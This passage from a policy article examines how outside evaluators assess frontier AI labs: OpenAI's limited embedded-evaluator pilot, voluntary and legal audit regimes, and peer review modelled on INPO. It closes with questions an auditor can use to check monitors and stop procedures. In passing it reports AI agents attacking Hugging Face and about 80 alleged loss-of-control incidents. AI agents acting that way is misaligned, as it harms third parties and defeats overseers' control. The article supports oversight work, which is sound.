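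These are serious organisations with worthwhile questions, but they have less access than Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

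The rule on interviews matters because news of a problem often stays with a few people. Suppose 100 employees work on a system and 5 of them have seen a warning sign. An assessor who interviews 20 people at random has about a 68% chance of reaching at least one of the five. If OpenAI chooses the 20, the chance could be zero. This could happen even if the company is hiding nothing, because it may not know who saw the warning. The leaders who dealt with the July break-in, for example, did not know what their staff had noticed in May.

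OpenAI also has a say in what assessors can publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) reports that Apollo cannot use what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence but may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI only uses internally. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws that attackers could use, but there is less reason to delay a finding that managers ignored an alert.

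thezvi makes a more important criticism, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An assessor might therefore learn a great deal about a model without finding out whether staff obeyed the rule to pause after 30 minutes. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support its point.

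The pilot also follows a dispute that could discourage staff from speaking. In October, OpenAI fired three safety employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were really fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot judge who is right. But one of the two, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, so his colleagues may become more cautious whatever the reason for his dismissal.

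### Voluntary pledges and legal powers

Six large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for breaking this pledge, but it has had some effect. OpenAI presents its November pilot as part of meeting the pledge, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

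Illinois bill SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A company cannot drop this legal duty as easily as a pledge. But the first audits under the law are more than a year away, and their value will depend on who chooses the auditors and what the auditors can see.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, require access to a model, including its source code, and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the rules mainly cover models that companies place on the EU market, whereas most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran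 on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

The table compares the arrangements already in place, and so leaves out Illinois.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot | White House accord | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to internal risk staff, with some exclusions | Narrow and different for each assessor | For each company to negotiate | The Commission can require it |
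| Independence | Anthropic chose METR, but METR reaches its own conclusions | OpenAI chose the assessors and approves staff for interview | Companies choose their evaluators | A public authority decides |
| Power to stop work | None | None | None | Can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the market |
| Publication | No veto; redactions allowed | Reports planned, with redactions and limits on some results | No common rules | No general duty to publish evaluations; the law protects trade secrets |
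| Progress by early December 2026 | Two reports on 5 November | Apollo's and Transluce's assessments under way | Cited by OpenAI as a reason for its pilot | Powers in force for four months |

None of the embedded evaluators can stop a training run. They could still have influence if a company agreed in advance how their findings would affect its decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions about frontier development. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. A laboratory could combine this with a safety case by agreeing to pause a run if evaluators disprove a claim the case depends on.

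### Whether competitors can police one another

Defenders of self-regulation point out that the industry has the best experts. INPO's reviewers could recognise a badly run control room because they had run good ones. Victor also distinguishes learning about new risks and teaching companies how to avoid them, which INPO does, from imposing rules and penalties. A body that only teaches can change its advice quickly as the technology changes, and companies may tell it things they would hide from a regulator.

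Rivalry between companies makes peer review harder in AI. American power companies in 1979 mostly had separate territories, so letting another company's engineer visit a plant did not help a competitor win customers. AI laboratories compete for the same customers and staff, and a visiting engineer could learn secrets worth billions of dollars. Live Science adds that peer review could become a public relations exercise, or a cartel that uses safety as an excuse to keep out smaller companies.

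Peers may also be unwilling to punish one another. A laboratory that criticises a rival harshly can expect the same treatment at its own review. Even a determined reviewer has few sanctions, as INPO found at Peach Bottom. Live Science argues that private regulation works only with public authority behind it, and Victor thinks that backing is missing in the United States.

Courts may supply some of the missing pressure. California sued OpenAI in November over about 80 incidents that the state's attorney general says involved a loss of control. Kierans and colleagues point out that a US court can find a company negligent even if it followed its industry's usual practice. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat owner responsible for lacking a working radio receiver, although few tugs carried one. An AI company that ignores a well-known audit standard could face a similar argument. However, lawsuits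 are slow and usually begin after the harm has occurred.

Laboratories can also fix the worst conflicts of interest without waiting for a law. INPO depends on fees from the companies it reviews, so industry money does not rule out honest review. The risk is greater when one company chooses and pays its own evaluator. Laboratories could pay into a common fund, managed by a body that assigns evaluators, sets one minimum level of access for all of them and bans other business between an evaluator and the company it assesses. They could also keep technical details confidential, as INPO does, while publishing the conclusions.

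### Questions for an outside reviewer

A reviewer with a few weeks at a laboratory cannot check everything, so the questions below focus on whether people do what the laboratory's documents describe. Each asks for evidence that would be hard to prepare specially for the visit.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the safety team know about every large training run and internal use of a model? | Records of computing use, compared with the safety team's own list |
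| Were the monitors working? | Machine logs for runs that the reviewer picks, and results for staged incidents that the reviewer has planted |
| What happened to the last serious warning? | The original messages with their times, and a private interview with the person who first noticed the problem |
| When did a safety objection last change a decision? | The written objection, the reply and the final decision, along with several objections that managers rejected |
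| Which claims does the current safety case depend on? | The latest test of each claim, with the version of the model that staff tested |
| Can staff stop a run tonight? | An unannounced drill on a harmless job, with the automatic stop disabled |
| What can agents do now that they could not do at the last review? | A dated list of new permissions, the person who approved each one and the reason |
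| Did the laboratory fix what the last reviewer found? | A new attempt to cause the same failure, made by the reviewer |
| What did the laboratory refuse to show? | A published list of refused requests, barred interviews and redactions |

The reviewer should choose runs and people at random wherever possible. If 60 randomly chosen runs all had working monitors, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 5% on the share of unmonitored runs. The same result from 60 runs that the laboratory chose would be weak evidence about the rest. If the laboratory refuses to provide the evidence for a question, the reviewer should record the question as unanswered rather than accept a written assurance.
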